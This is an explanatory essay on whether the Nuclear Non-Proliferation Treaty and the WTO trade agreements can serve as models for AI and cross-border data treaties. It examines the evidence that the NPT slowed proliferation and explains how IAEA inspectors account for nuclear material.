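# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the WTO Agreements as Precedents for AI and Data-Governance Treaties

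## What are the NPT and the WTO agreements, and why are they compared with AI and data rules?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement in which nearly every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five countries that had already tested them have promised not to pass them on. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, is an international body whose members trade under common agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. People who propose limits on advanced AI often use the NPT as a model, while people who propose rules for moving data between countries often use the WTO agreements.

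The nuclear comparison is the more familiar of the two. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI published a memo predicting a need for "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear material, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intelligence. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, took up the phrase that year in the magazine Asterisk, with reservations. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric and the press and thinks it is steering policy off course. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz explains that the comparison appeals because both technologies can do great good and great harm, the harm could reach whole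 societies, and the rivalry over AI recalls the Cold War arms race. There are other models, such as product safety law, which the European Union's AI Act borrows from.

The trade comparison has a more practical origin. A company that sells cloud storage or payment processing abroad has to move data across borders, so a government that restricts data transfers also restricts trade in these services.

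### The bargain in the NPT

Ireland proposed a first United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, but serious negotiation began only in 1965, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. By then five countries had nuclear weapons, and many people expected a lot more to follow. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

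The NPT divides its parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The full text, available from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, six of which set out the treaty's bargain.

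Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone at all, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II is the matching promise from the other side: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and will not seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a party cannot escape by describing its bomb as a tool for civil engineering. (India, which has never joined, gave its 1974 test a peaceful label of that kind.)

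To verify compliance, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards at home, though they may volunteer facilities for inspection. No party may export nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to the material.

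In return, Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that the article allows national plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so a country can come very close to building a weapon without breaking the treaty.

In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states also get Article VI, under which all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The duty is to negotiate, and it has no deadline. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, but it makes the judgement itself. North Korea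 announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in May 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties; India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that this year's review conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and the next review will be in 2031.

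### An inspectorate older than the treaty

The IAEA already existed when countries negotiated the NPT. President Eisenhower had proposed an agency of this sort in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and *Ten Years Old*, an IAEA anniversary article, reports that the agency's Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, eleven years before the treaty opened for signature.

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices it, and these roles conflict somewhat. Its Statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and also to ensure, so far as it can, that its own assistance does not serve any military purpose. The agency divides its budget between the two roles. In 2020 it spent about 148 million euros on verification, roughly 39 percent of the total, according to Department of Energy figures.

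Under the Statute alone, inspectors could apply safeguards only to what the agency had supplied or supervised, or where states asked them to. Article III of the NPT made safeguards mandatory for every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined, by requiring each one to conclude an agreement with the agency. AI has no comparable agency whose powers a treaty could extend.

### From the GATT to the WTO

The trade system also began with something smaller than its founders had planned. After the Second World War, the United States and the United Kingdom led negotiations for an International Trade Organization (ITO), hoping to prevent a return of the protectionism that had damaged most economies between the wars. Because those talks would take time, a group of states made a quicker deal, the GATT, limited mainly to tariffs. It took less than a year to negotiate and entered into force provisionally on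 1 January 1948 with 23 signatories (McRae 2021, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). The US Senate never ratified the ITO's charter. The GATT stayed provisional for 47 years, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*, and had 128 parties by the time the WTO absorbed it.

Three of its rules are the most important, and an invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a country has agreed to charge no more than 10 percent on imported bicycles. That ceiling is a tariff binding, and the country writes it into a schedule attached to the agreement. It may charge 4 percent, but not 12. SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's trade office, stresses that a member cannot revoke such a concession on its own.

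Now suppose the country lowers the duty to 4 percent for bicycles from one partner. Most-favoured-nation treatment, in Article I of the GATT, requires it to charge 4 percent on bicycles from every other member as well, "immediately and unconditionally". Customs unions and free trade areas are a large exception. The name is misleading, because under the rule no member is favoured. National treatment, in Article III, applies once the bicycle is inside the country: the government may not tax or regulate it more harshly than a similar domestic one. Without this rule, a government could cut its tariff and then replace it with a sales tax on foreign bicycles.

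Governments would not have signed the agreements without exceptions. Article XX of the GATT permits measures that protect, among other things, public morals, human and animal health, and exhaustible natural resources, as long as governments do not use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. McRae writes that, under the GATT, people could only speculate about whether those words leave the judgement wholly to the member. WTO panels have since had to rule on the question.

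The move to the WTO required countries to accept more of the trade rules. In the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations (1973–1979), governments had added separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and government procurement. Each government could choose which codes to sign, and none was accepted by all members. The next round, the Uruguay Round, produced a single package in 1994. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the main agreements are "binding on all Members", including the new General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the one most closely related to data. A country could not accept the goods rules without the services rules, and it cannot later withdraw from only one of them. It can leave the entire package with six months' notice and without giving a reason.

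A small annex of plurilateral agreements, such as those on civil aircraft and government procurement, binds only the members that choose to join. But adding a new one requires consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. A member that does not want to join a WTO agreement on data can therefore block other members from adding one among themselves.

### The terms used for AI and data

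*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, nearly all of it from specialised chips in data centres. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran at full speed for 100 days. Treaty designers are interested in compute because it is physical. Robichaud suggested in Asterisk that compute is probably the limiting factor in AI, as enriched uranium and plutonium are in nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can locate and observe the large clusters.

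A *training run* uses most of that computing in one stretch. During the run, developers repeatedly feed data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without repeating the training. Copying them is as easy as copying any other large file.

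*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models drop out of this category within about a year, as more capable ones are released. The NPT defines its central category, nuclear-weapon states, by a fixed date in 1967, and it gives each of those states a veto over amendments, which makes the treaty very hard to change. An AI treaty with such a rigid definition would soon regulate the wrong models.

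A *cross-border data rule* is any law or treaty provision that determines whether data may leave a country, and on what conditions. Some restrict transfers, for example by forbidding hospitals to send patient records abroad or by imposing data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Others limit such restrictions. For example, a trade agreement may commit governments not to impose localisation.

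### A prohibition to verify, or an exchange to keep in balance

The two regimes differ most in the consequences of a single breach. If a non-nuclear-weapon state secretly diverts plutonium and builds a bomb, no later compensation can restore its neighbours' security, so they need to learn of the diversion before the bomb is built. Article III of the NPT therefore makes "preventing diversion" the purpose of safeguards, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of the most readily usable material within about a month.

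A trade breach is different. If the country in the earlier example raises its bicycle tariff to 12 percent, foreign manufacturers lose sales, and an economist can estimate how much. The injured government can bring a case and, if it wins and the offender does not comply, may get permission to withdraw trade benefits of its own. This can take years, during which trade continues. The WTO agreement's preamble describes its purpose as "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements", and the GATT's drafters protected the balance of such a deal as well as its rules. Under Article XXIII, as McRae explains, a member can complain that another's action has "nullified or impaired" a benefit it expected, even when the action broke no rule.

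The distinction is not absolute, because the NPT also contains an exchange, in which states accept restraint in return for technology and disarmament talks. After the United Nations conference in 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they cannot count on one side of this exchange while neglecting the other. But if disarmament talks do not take place, nobody can calculate what they were worth and reduce the duty not to build a bomb by the same amount.

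Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, treats an AI limit as a prohibition. If one training run could produce a system that escapes human control, a treaty would need a way to detect the run before it finished, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect diverted material. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, adds that the gain from cheating would be enormous if the resulting system did roughly what its makers wanted, and concludes that the penalty should be more than proportionate to that gain. This differs sharply from the WTO, where trade retaliation is meant to match the damage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If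 they are right, each government would have less reason to cheat but would still want evidence that the other was holding back.

Other AI limits have little in common with a ban on bombs. Much of the harm that worries Gibbons comes from people misusing a model after a company releases it. A developer that skips a required safety test may cause a disaster, some fraud, or no harm at all. In 2023, Robichaud found no consensus on which AI activities were unsafe, whereas everyone at the NPT talks knew what a nuclear explosion was.

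Data rules only partly resemble the trade problems the WTO handles. A foreign payroll company that loses customers because of a data-localisation law can show the losses in its accounts. But when a transfer gives a foreign intelligence service a population's genetic records or its soldiers' movements, the harm doesn't appear in any accounts, and compensation can't reverse the copying.

The two problems can also overlap. Sending model weights to a buyer abroad is a cross-border data transfer. A trade rule that guarantees the free movement of data would cover that transfer unless the rule included an exception, and a non-proliferation rule for AI might forbid the same transfer.

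## Has the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). That is far fewer than President Kennedy warned of on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He answered that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Robichaud, in Asterisk, draws lessons for AI from the gap between such forecasts and the outcome.

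The gap between Kennedy's warning and the outcome does not show that the NPT was the cause. Kennedy was describing what might happen without a test ban, five years before the NPT opened for signature. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a partial ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere. If Kennedy was right about the value of such a ban, the spread he feared had become less likely before serious talks on the NPT began.

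The forecasts of the period may also have been too high. Moeed Yusuf, whose survey Robichaud cites, found that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. Robichaud attributes some of this pessimism to the assumption that the obstacles were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. If forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and overlooked how few wanted one, their error explains part of the gap between the forecasts and the actual spread.

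Kennedy's source was a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. The first four built their weapons outside the NPT (China and Israel before it came into force), and the other four all joined it. But countries chose whether to join, and those that wanted a bomb had an obvious reason to stay out, so this pattern does not by itself show that the treaty slowed the spread of weapons.

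It also matters when the count begins. Six countries had the bomb by 1970, when the treaty came into force, including China, which tested one in 1964, and Israel, which secretly built one in 1967. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea followed, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), Tom Sauer counts five nuclear states when the treaty was signed and nine now, and argues that if each additional nuclear state is a problem, the regime has failed. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* was the subject of the roundtable, replied that many people had expected far more. Campbell Craig, who wrote the introduction, thinks the old predictions prove little but guesses that there would be more nuclear states today without the regime.

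### Countries that never wanted a bomb

Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 10 are considering them. The 90 sign a treaty against the weapons, the 10 stay out, and 5 of those 10 build a bomb. Half of the non-members and none of the members now have nuclear weapons, but the treaty changed no country's plans. Social scientists call this a selection problem. The political scientist Richard Betts made this argument about the NPT, calling it an effect of nonproliferation rather than a cause.

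Now suppose that 4 of the 10 sign under pressure from an ally and then drop their plans because inspectors would probably catch them. The treaty has changed four decisions, but the records show only 94 members without bombs and don't distinguish the 4 from the other 90. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Washington research institute CSIS, Bressler adds the case of a government that inherits the treaty from its predecessors. Its leaders may want a bomb and regret the signature, yet stay in because expelling the inspectors would reveal their intentions.

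What governments say about their motives is of limited help. A country that joined reluctantly will claim it never wanted a bomb, to avoid suspicion, and a country that never wanted one may be under suspicion anyway. The reasons for joining the treaty also overlap with the reasons for not building weapons. The chapter *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups explanations for joining under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. A government that feels safe, for example, is more willing to sign and also has less use for a bomb.

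### What the statistical studies found

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found 13 earlier statistical studies that tested for a link between the NPT and proliferation. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

All such studies have to draw on the same few nuclear programmes, which makes the split in their findings less surprising. Governments keep these programmes secret, and historians disagree about when several of them began and ended. Changing one starting date, or adding a case after an archive opens, can change a study's result. Because the 13 studies rely on the same cases, they are not 13 independent pieces of evidence.

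Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to address the selection problem directly. Their data cover 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, using several variables, including its preferences about treaties. They then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that had similar estimates. This compares countries that seemed about equally inclined to join, which is fairer than comparing Denmark with Pakistan.

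In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14 percent for members. The study also found that members were less likely to succeed in getting a weapon.

If each year were independent of the others, the annual figures would give a member about an 11 percent chance of pursuing a weapon at some point in a decade (1 − 0.9886¹⁰), compared with about 50 percent for a non-member (1 − 0.9335¹⁰).

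But the years are almost certainly not independent. Weapons programmes last for years, so a country that is pursuing a bomb this year, or not pursuing one, will probably be doing the same next year. At the opposite extreme, about one non-member in 15 would pursue a weapon every year and the rest never would. The chance over ten years would then still be 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. The true figures must lie between these extremes. The relative difference between members and non-members is large in both calculations, but the 50 percent figure should not be quoted as a finding.

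Bressler calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the matter. The ideal experiment would run history twice, once with the NPT and once without it, and the next best would assign membership at random. Neither is possible. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such questions "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data cannot separate the cause from the factors that accompany it. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, which excludes a leader's secret wish for a bomb.

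Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the gap and used a sensitivity analysis to test how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence the data to overturn their result. They found that the influence would have to be quite strong. This is less reassuring here than it would be in most research, because there is an obvious candidate for such a factor. A hidden ambition to build a bomb could strongly affect both whether a country joins and whether it starts a programme. The bias could also make the treaty look less effective than it is. If some governments joined as cover for their plans, the members' figure includes them, and the treaty's effect on the other members would be larger than the estimate.

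By 2000 nearly every country had joined, so very few non-members were left to match with members in the later years. The data also stop before North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

### How a treaty could change a decision

The numbers alone are not enough to settle the question. In a companion essay, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler argues that the treaty gives governments a practical reason to hold back, mainly through the information it provides. Before inspections, governments often learned of a rival's bomb from its first test. Robichaud mentions a 1949 US intelligence report that put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. China's test in 1964 surprised both superpowers.

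An inspected country has to assume that a secret programme may be discovered in time for others to impose sanctions or use force. Detection is not certain, because inspectors have missed programmes before, the best-known case being Iraq's before 1991. Bressler also points out that a country's own nuclear power plant operators depend on foreign fuel and equipment, which gives them reasons to press their government to keep its promises.

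Deterrence of this sort leaves little evidence, because there is rarely a record of a programme that a government decided not to start. Bressler therefore concludes only that the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop. Sceptics are right that the NPT has no means of enforcement of its own, but sanctions and air strikes depend on knowing what to target, and the treaty helps provide that information.

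A treaty could slow the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat even if it attracted only countries already willing to forgo them. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements, taken together, can show other governments which countries are willing. A country that is confident its neighbour does not intend to build nuclear weapons has less reason to start a programme of its own.

### American pressure, alliances and domestic politics

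Other factors also held proliferation back, and New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* warns that some of them may have had a stronger effect than the treaty. Robichaud lists security guarantees to allies, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the weapons. During the Cold War, an ally that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up its nuclear ambitions.

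Fear of losing American protection did more to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme than ratifying the NPT did. President Park Chung-hee's government began the programme secretly in the early 1970s, partly because it doubted American protection after the United States withdrew a division of its troops from the country. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while it was still trying to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and American help with civilian reactors, and South Korea cancelled it early in 1976.

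Taiwan offers weaker evidence that the treaty slowed proliferation. It ratified the NPT in 1970 but continued its nuclear weapons research. William Burr, who edits declassified US documents at the National Security Archive, dates that research from 1966 to 1988. The United States made the government stop in the 1970s, and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for America. The treaty gave American officials a promise to hold Taiwan to, though they might have pressed just as hard without one.

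South Africa, by contrast, built six warheads outside the treaty and began to dismantle them around 1989, before joining in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and a new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. Domestic politics and a safer region explain the decision better than the NPT does. A data set that starts with membership would show the selection problem, because it would record South Africa from 1991 only as a treaty member without weapons. The treaty probably contributed by offering a recognised way to prove that the weapons were gone.

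Ukraine also made a bargain, giving up the Soviet weapons it had inherited in 1991 in return for economic and security assistance. In its introduction to Ukrainian documents from 1992 and 1993, the Wilson Center describes the United States and its allies as focusing overwhelmingly on disarmament and neglecting all other dealings with the new country. The NPT limited Ukraine's options in one respect, because the treaty's 1967 cut-off date meant that Ukraine could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

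In all four cases, much of the restraint came from something other than the treaty, and in three of them that was largely American pressure. But four cases can't show what would have happened in the rest of the world without the treaty, and people remember these countries because the treaty was not enough to restrain them. A country that quietly gave up the idea of building weapons because it faced inspections would not have produced a crisis to study.

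### Did the pressure need the treaty?

Most recent work treats pressure and the treaty as parts of the same system. Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that the United States built up the regime by persuading other countries to commit to it, through diplomacy, inducements and sometimes coercion. The book examines Indonesia, Japan, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba, and finds that security interests, domestic politics and the fairness of the bargain explain these countries' choices less well than US efforts do. Nicholas Miller, another contributor to the Craig and colleagues roundtable, thinks Gibbons understates the coercion. Gibbons explains why countries commit to the treaty, but this is limited evidence that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country that joins when the United States insists may not have wanted them anyway.

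*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) models the United States and the Soviet Union as acting rather like a cartel, working together to force reluctant countries to comply. Coercing every country would take too many resources, so the superpowers can pressure the difficult cases only if most countries comply voluntarily. The treaty's bargain gives most countries a reason to do so. Coe and Vaynman tested the model against data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and found support for it. If the theory is correct, the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* reaches a related result by treating proliferation as many local rivalries, in which the superpowers can restrain the rivals with a suitable mix of threats and bribes.

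Bressler finds the collusion model convincing for the Cold War but incomplete, since the treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of the two colluding powers. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, and in 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. Gibbons's account could partly explain this, because a single dominant power might be able to sustain the treaty as two once did, but it would also mean that the regime weakens as American power declines.

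The membership chapter of Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that American pressure does not explain well the changes in who joined the NPT and when. Countries were more likely to join when the regime looked effective, with many members, strong verification and a record of enforcement. Kaplow illustrates this with the ratification debates in Australia and Switzerland. The compliance chapter applies similar reasoning to existing members. Each is willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as others do, so several years with few violations make further violations less likely, while widespread cheating would make them more likely. Kaplow finds support for this in Japan's deliberations over the years and in data on weapons programmes by NPT members.

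This approach avoids part of the selection problem, because a government chooses whether to join but has little control over how well 190 others have behaved. However, anything that affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War, could produce a similar pattern.

Jeffrey Knopf, a specialist in nonproliferation, wrote in a review of Kaplow's book that it shows the NPT has slowed proliferation. Knopf also noted the book's less welcome finding that the treaty has helped spread nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. Some members have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons while becoming better able to build them. Kaplow warns in the book's *Conclusion* that this link between the treaty and latency could make confidence in the regime misplaced.

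The evidence suggests that the NPT probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much. The treaty also relied heavily on alliances, threats and export controls, which an AI treaty would not automatically acquire by copying the NPT's articles.

Those supports are now changing. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says relations between the United States and its allies are fraying. In 2025 several European governments, including Germany's, indicated that they wanted nuclear arrangements with France and the United Kingdom in addition to American protection. They were asking to share in those countries' deterrents, not to build their own. If American guarantees were the main reason allies did not build nuclear weapons, more of them may start to consider it. If Kaplow is right about the track record, the first ally to build a weapon would also weaken restraint among countries that never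 had a guarantee.

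## How do inspectors check that nuclear material has not been diverted?

Inspectors check a country's nuclear stocks much as auditors check a company's accounts. The country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and the IAEA compares those reports with its own counts and measurements. Inspectors are trying to detect *diversion*, the removal of declared material for a weapon or an unknown purpose. If inspections deter governments, as Bressler argues, the deterrent depends on how likely inspectors are to notice a diversion, and how soon.

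Inspectors follow procedures from INFCIRC/153, a model agreement that the IAEA drew up soon after the NPT came into force. Each non-nuclear-weapon state's own agreement follows this model. The model's stated objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors rely mainly on accounting for the material, supplemented by seals and cameras.

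Uranium and plutonium suit this approach unusually well. The IAEA (1983), in a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards, pointed out that most nuclear materials are easy to detect and measure, unlike poison gases or bacteria. In the early years they were also scarce and expensive, and only a few countries had any, so tracking could begin before large unrecorded stocks existed. (People who want to verify limits on AI hope to keep track of advanced chips in a similar way.)

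### From the declaration to the Board

A country first sends the IAEA design information for each nuclear plant. IAEA staff use it to work out where material enters and leaves and which checks the plant needs. They agree the details with the country. Each plant contains one or more *material balance areas*, zones for which the operator measures everything that goes in or out. The operator keeps a running record for each area, and the national authority sends the IAEA an opening inventory and then regular reports of changes.

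Inspectors can use figures from the government under suspicion because reporting commits the government to specific numbers that they can test. If it falsifies its records, it has to keep them consistent with every later measurement.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the reports the IAEA has received, then compare the material with the records. At an ordinary power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel arrives in large assemblies with serial numbers. Plants that handle powders and liquids are much harder to inspect. There, inspectors weigh containers, take measurements with radiation detectors and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

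Inspectors don't need to measure everything if they choose what to measure at random. Suppose a store holds 200 containers and the operator has emptied 10 of them. Inspectors who open 40 containers at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If the operator knew in advance which 40 they would open, the chance would be zero.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their previous measurement of the contents. Cameras film places such as the pools where reactors store used fuel, so that there would be a record of any removal.

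INFCIRC/153 limits the inspectors' powers by requiring the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly with the running of its plants. The agency's Statute also allows the government to send officials to accompany the inspectors, provided the officials do not delay or obstruct them.

After the inspections, IAEA staff must state how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area and how accurate that figure is. The agency reports its conclusions every year to its Board of Governors, a body of member states. For a country with no problems, the IAEA usually concludes that the material under safeguards "remained in peaceful activities".

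The IAEA can raise the alarm without proving a diversion, because its Director General must also tell the Board when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. A government that turns inspectors away or restricts their equipment can therefore trigger a report even if no material is missing. By 1983 there had been two such reports, both about countries with older agreements outside the NPT. The Board and the UN Security Council make a political decision about how to respond to a report, and their response has often been the weaker part of the system.

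### How much material, and how soon?

INFCIRC/153 does not define "significant" or "timely". An advisory group of technical experts proposed values for both terms in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and still uses them.

A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It includes material that would be lost during manufacturing. The quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium match estimates in a 1967 United Nations report. In highly enriched uranium, at least 20 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 0.7 percent in natural uranium.

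The *detection goal* is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. It is supposed to correspond roughly to the *conversion time*, which is how long a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives figures for both.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
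|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals largely determine how often inspectors visit. They need to check a store of separated plutonium about once a month and a store of low-enriched uranium about once a year.

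Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that many people mistake significant quantities for the minimum needed to build a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg instead of the IAEA's 8 kg. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group where Cochran worked, argued for cutting the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that countries with advanced techniques could use less, but called these special cases.

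The table also has an awkward jump at 20 percent enrichment. In the table, 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent is one significant quantity. Cochran calculates that if a country enriched the same uranium further, it would have enough for three significant quantities.

Moore explains why the numbers are hard to change. If the IAEA cut the value for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra visits. The choice of 8 kg therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments will fund.

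### Why the books never quite balance

The central calculation for each material balance area is:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end with 120 kg. If the inspectors find 118 kg, the material unaccounted for is 2 kg. That would be alarming in a store of sealed containers, but it may not be a sign of diversion in a plant that processes liquids, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and every measurement has an error.

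These errors become serious at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 1 percent plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. Cochran gives the usual accounting difference at such plants as 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium processed. For this plant, that is 40 to 80 kg a year, or 5 to 10 significant quantities.

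The IAEA can't raise the alarm at every difference of 8 kg, because plants that had diverted nothing would often trigger it. Suppose that without any diversion, the annual difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 40 kg, and that the IAEA accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. It would then have to ignore any difference below about 66 kg (1.645 × 40). If the operator removed 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 7 percent. The accounts alone would give a 95 percent chance of detection only if about 130 kg (16 significant quantities) were missing.

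Taking stock more often helps. The same plant handles about 670 kg of plutonium in a month, and 0.5 to 1 percent of that is 3 to 7 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. But measuring the contents of equipment while it is running adds further errors, and an operator could remove a little each month so that no single month stood out. The IAEA calls this *protracted* diversion, as opposed to *abrupt* diversion.

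At large plants, inspectors therefore need other measures to make up for the limits of the accounts. They check that the builders followed the declared design, with no hidden pipe leading out of the process area, and use cameras, seals and radiation detectors to monitor the remaining exits. These devices can't determine whether 8 kg is missing from a total of 8,000 kg, but they can show whether anyone carried plutonium out through a door.

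Cochran concludes that a country with a large reprocessing plant could remove a significant quantity in about a month, with little chance of detection unless someone informed on it. A month is the fast end of the range, since accounting differences of 40 to 80 kg a year would conceal 8 kg in about five to ten weeks. The calculation shows that the accounts are too imprecise for a plant of this size, but it does not show that the cameras and detectors would also fail.

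### Iraq and the material nobody had declared

All of these checks begin with what the country declares, and Iraq showed that they can miss what a country does not declare. Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted inspections. Israel bombed a research reactor there in 1981, and two years later the IAEA's booklet maintained that Iraq had been meeting its safeguards obligations. The booklet also said that the inspections planned for the reactor would have been "more than adequate to detect any attempted diversion".

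That may have been true of the reactor. But after the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an advanced secret weapons programme, with undeclared plants for enriching uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had been looking at the declared material in other buildings.

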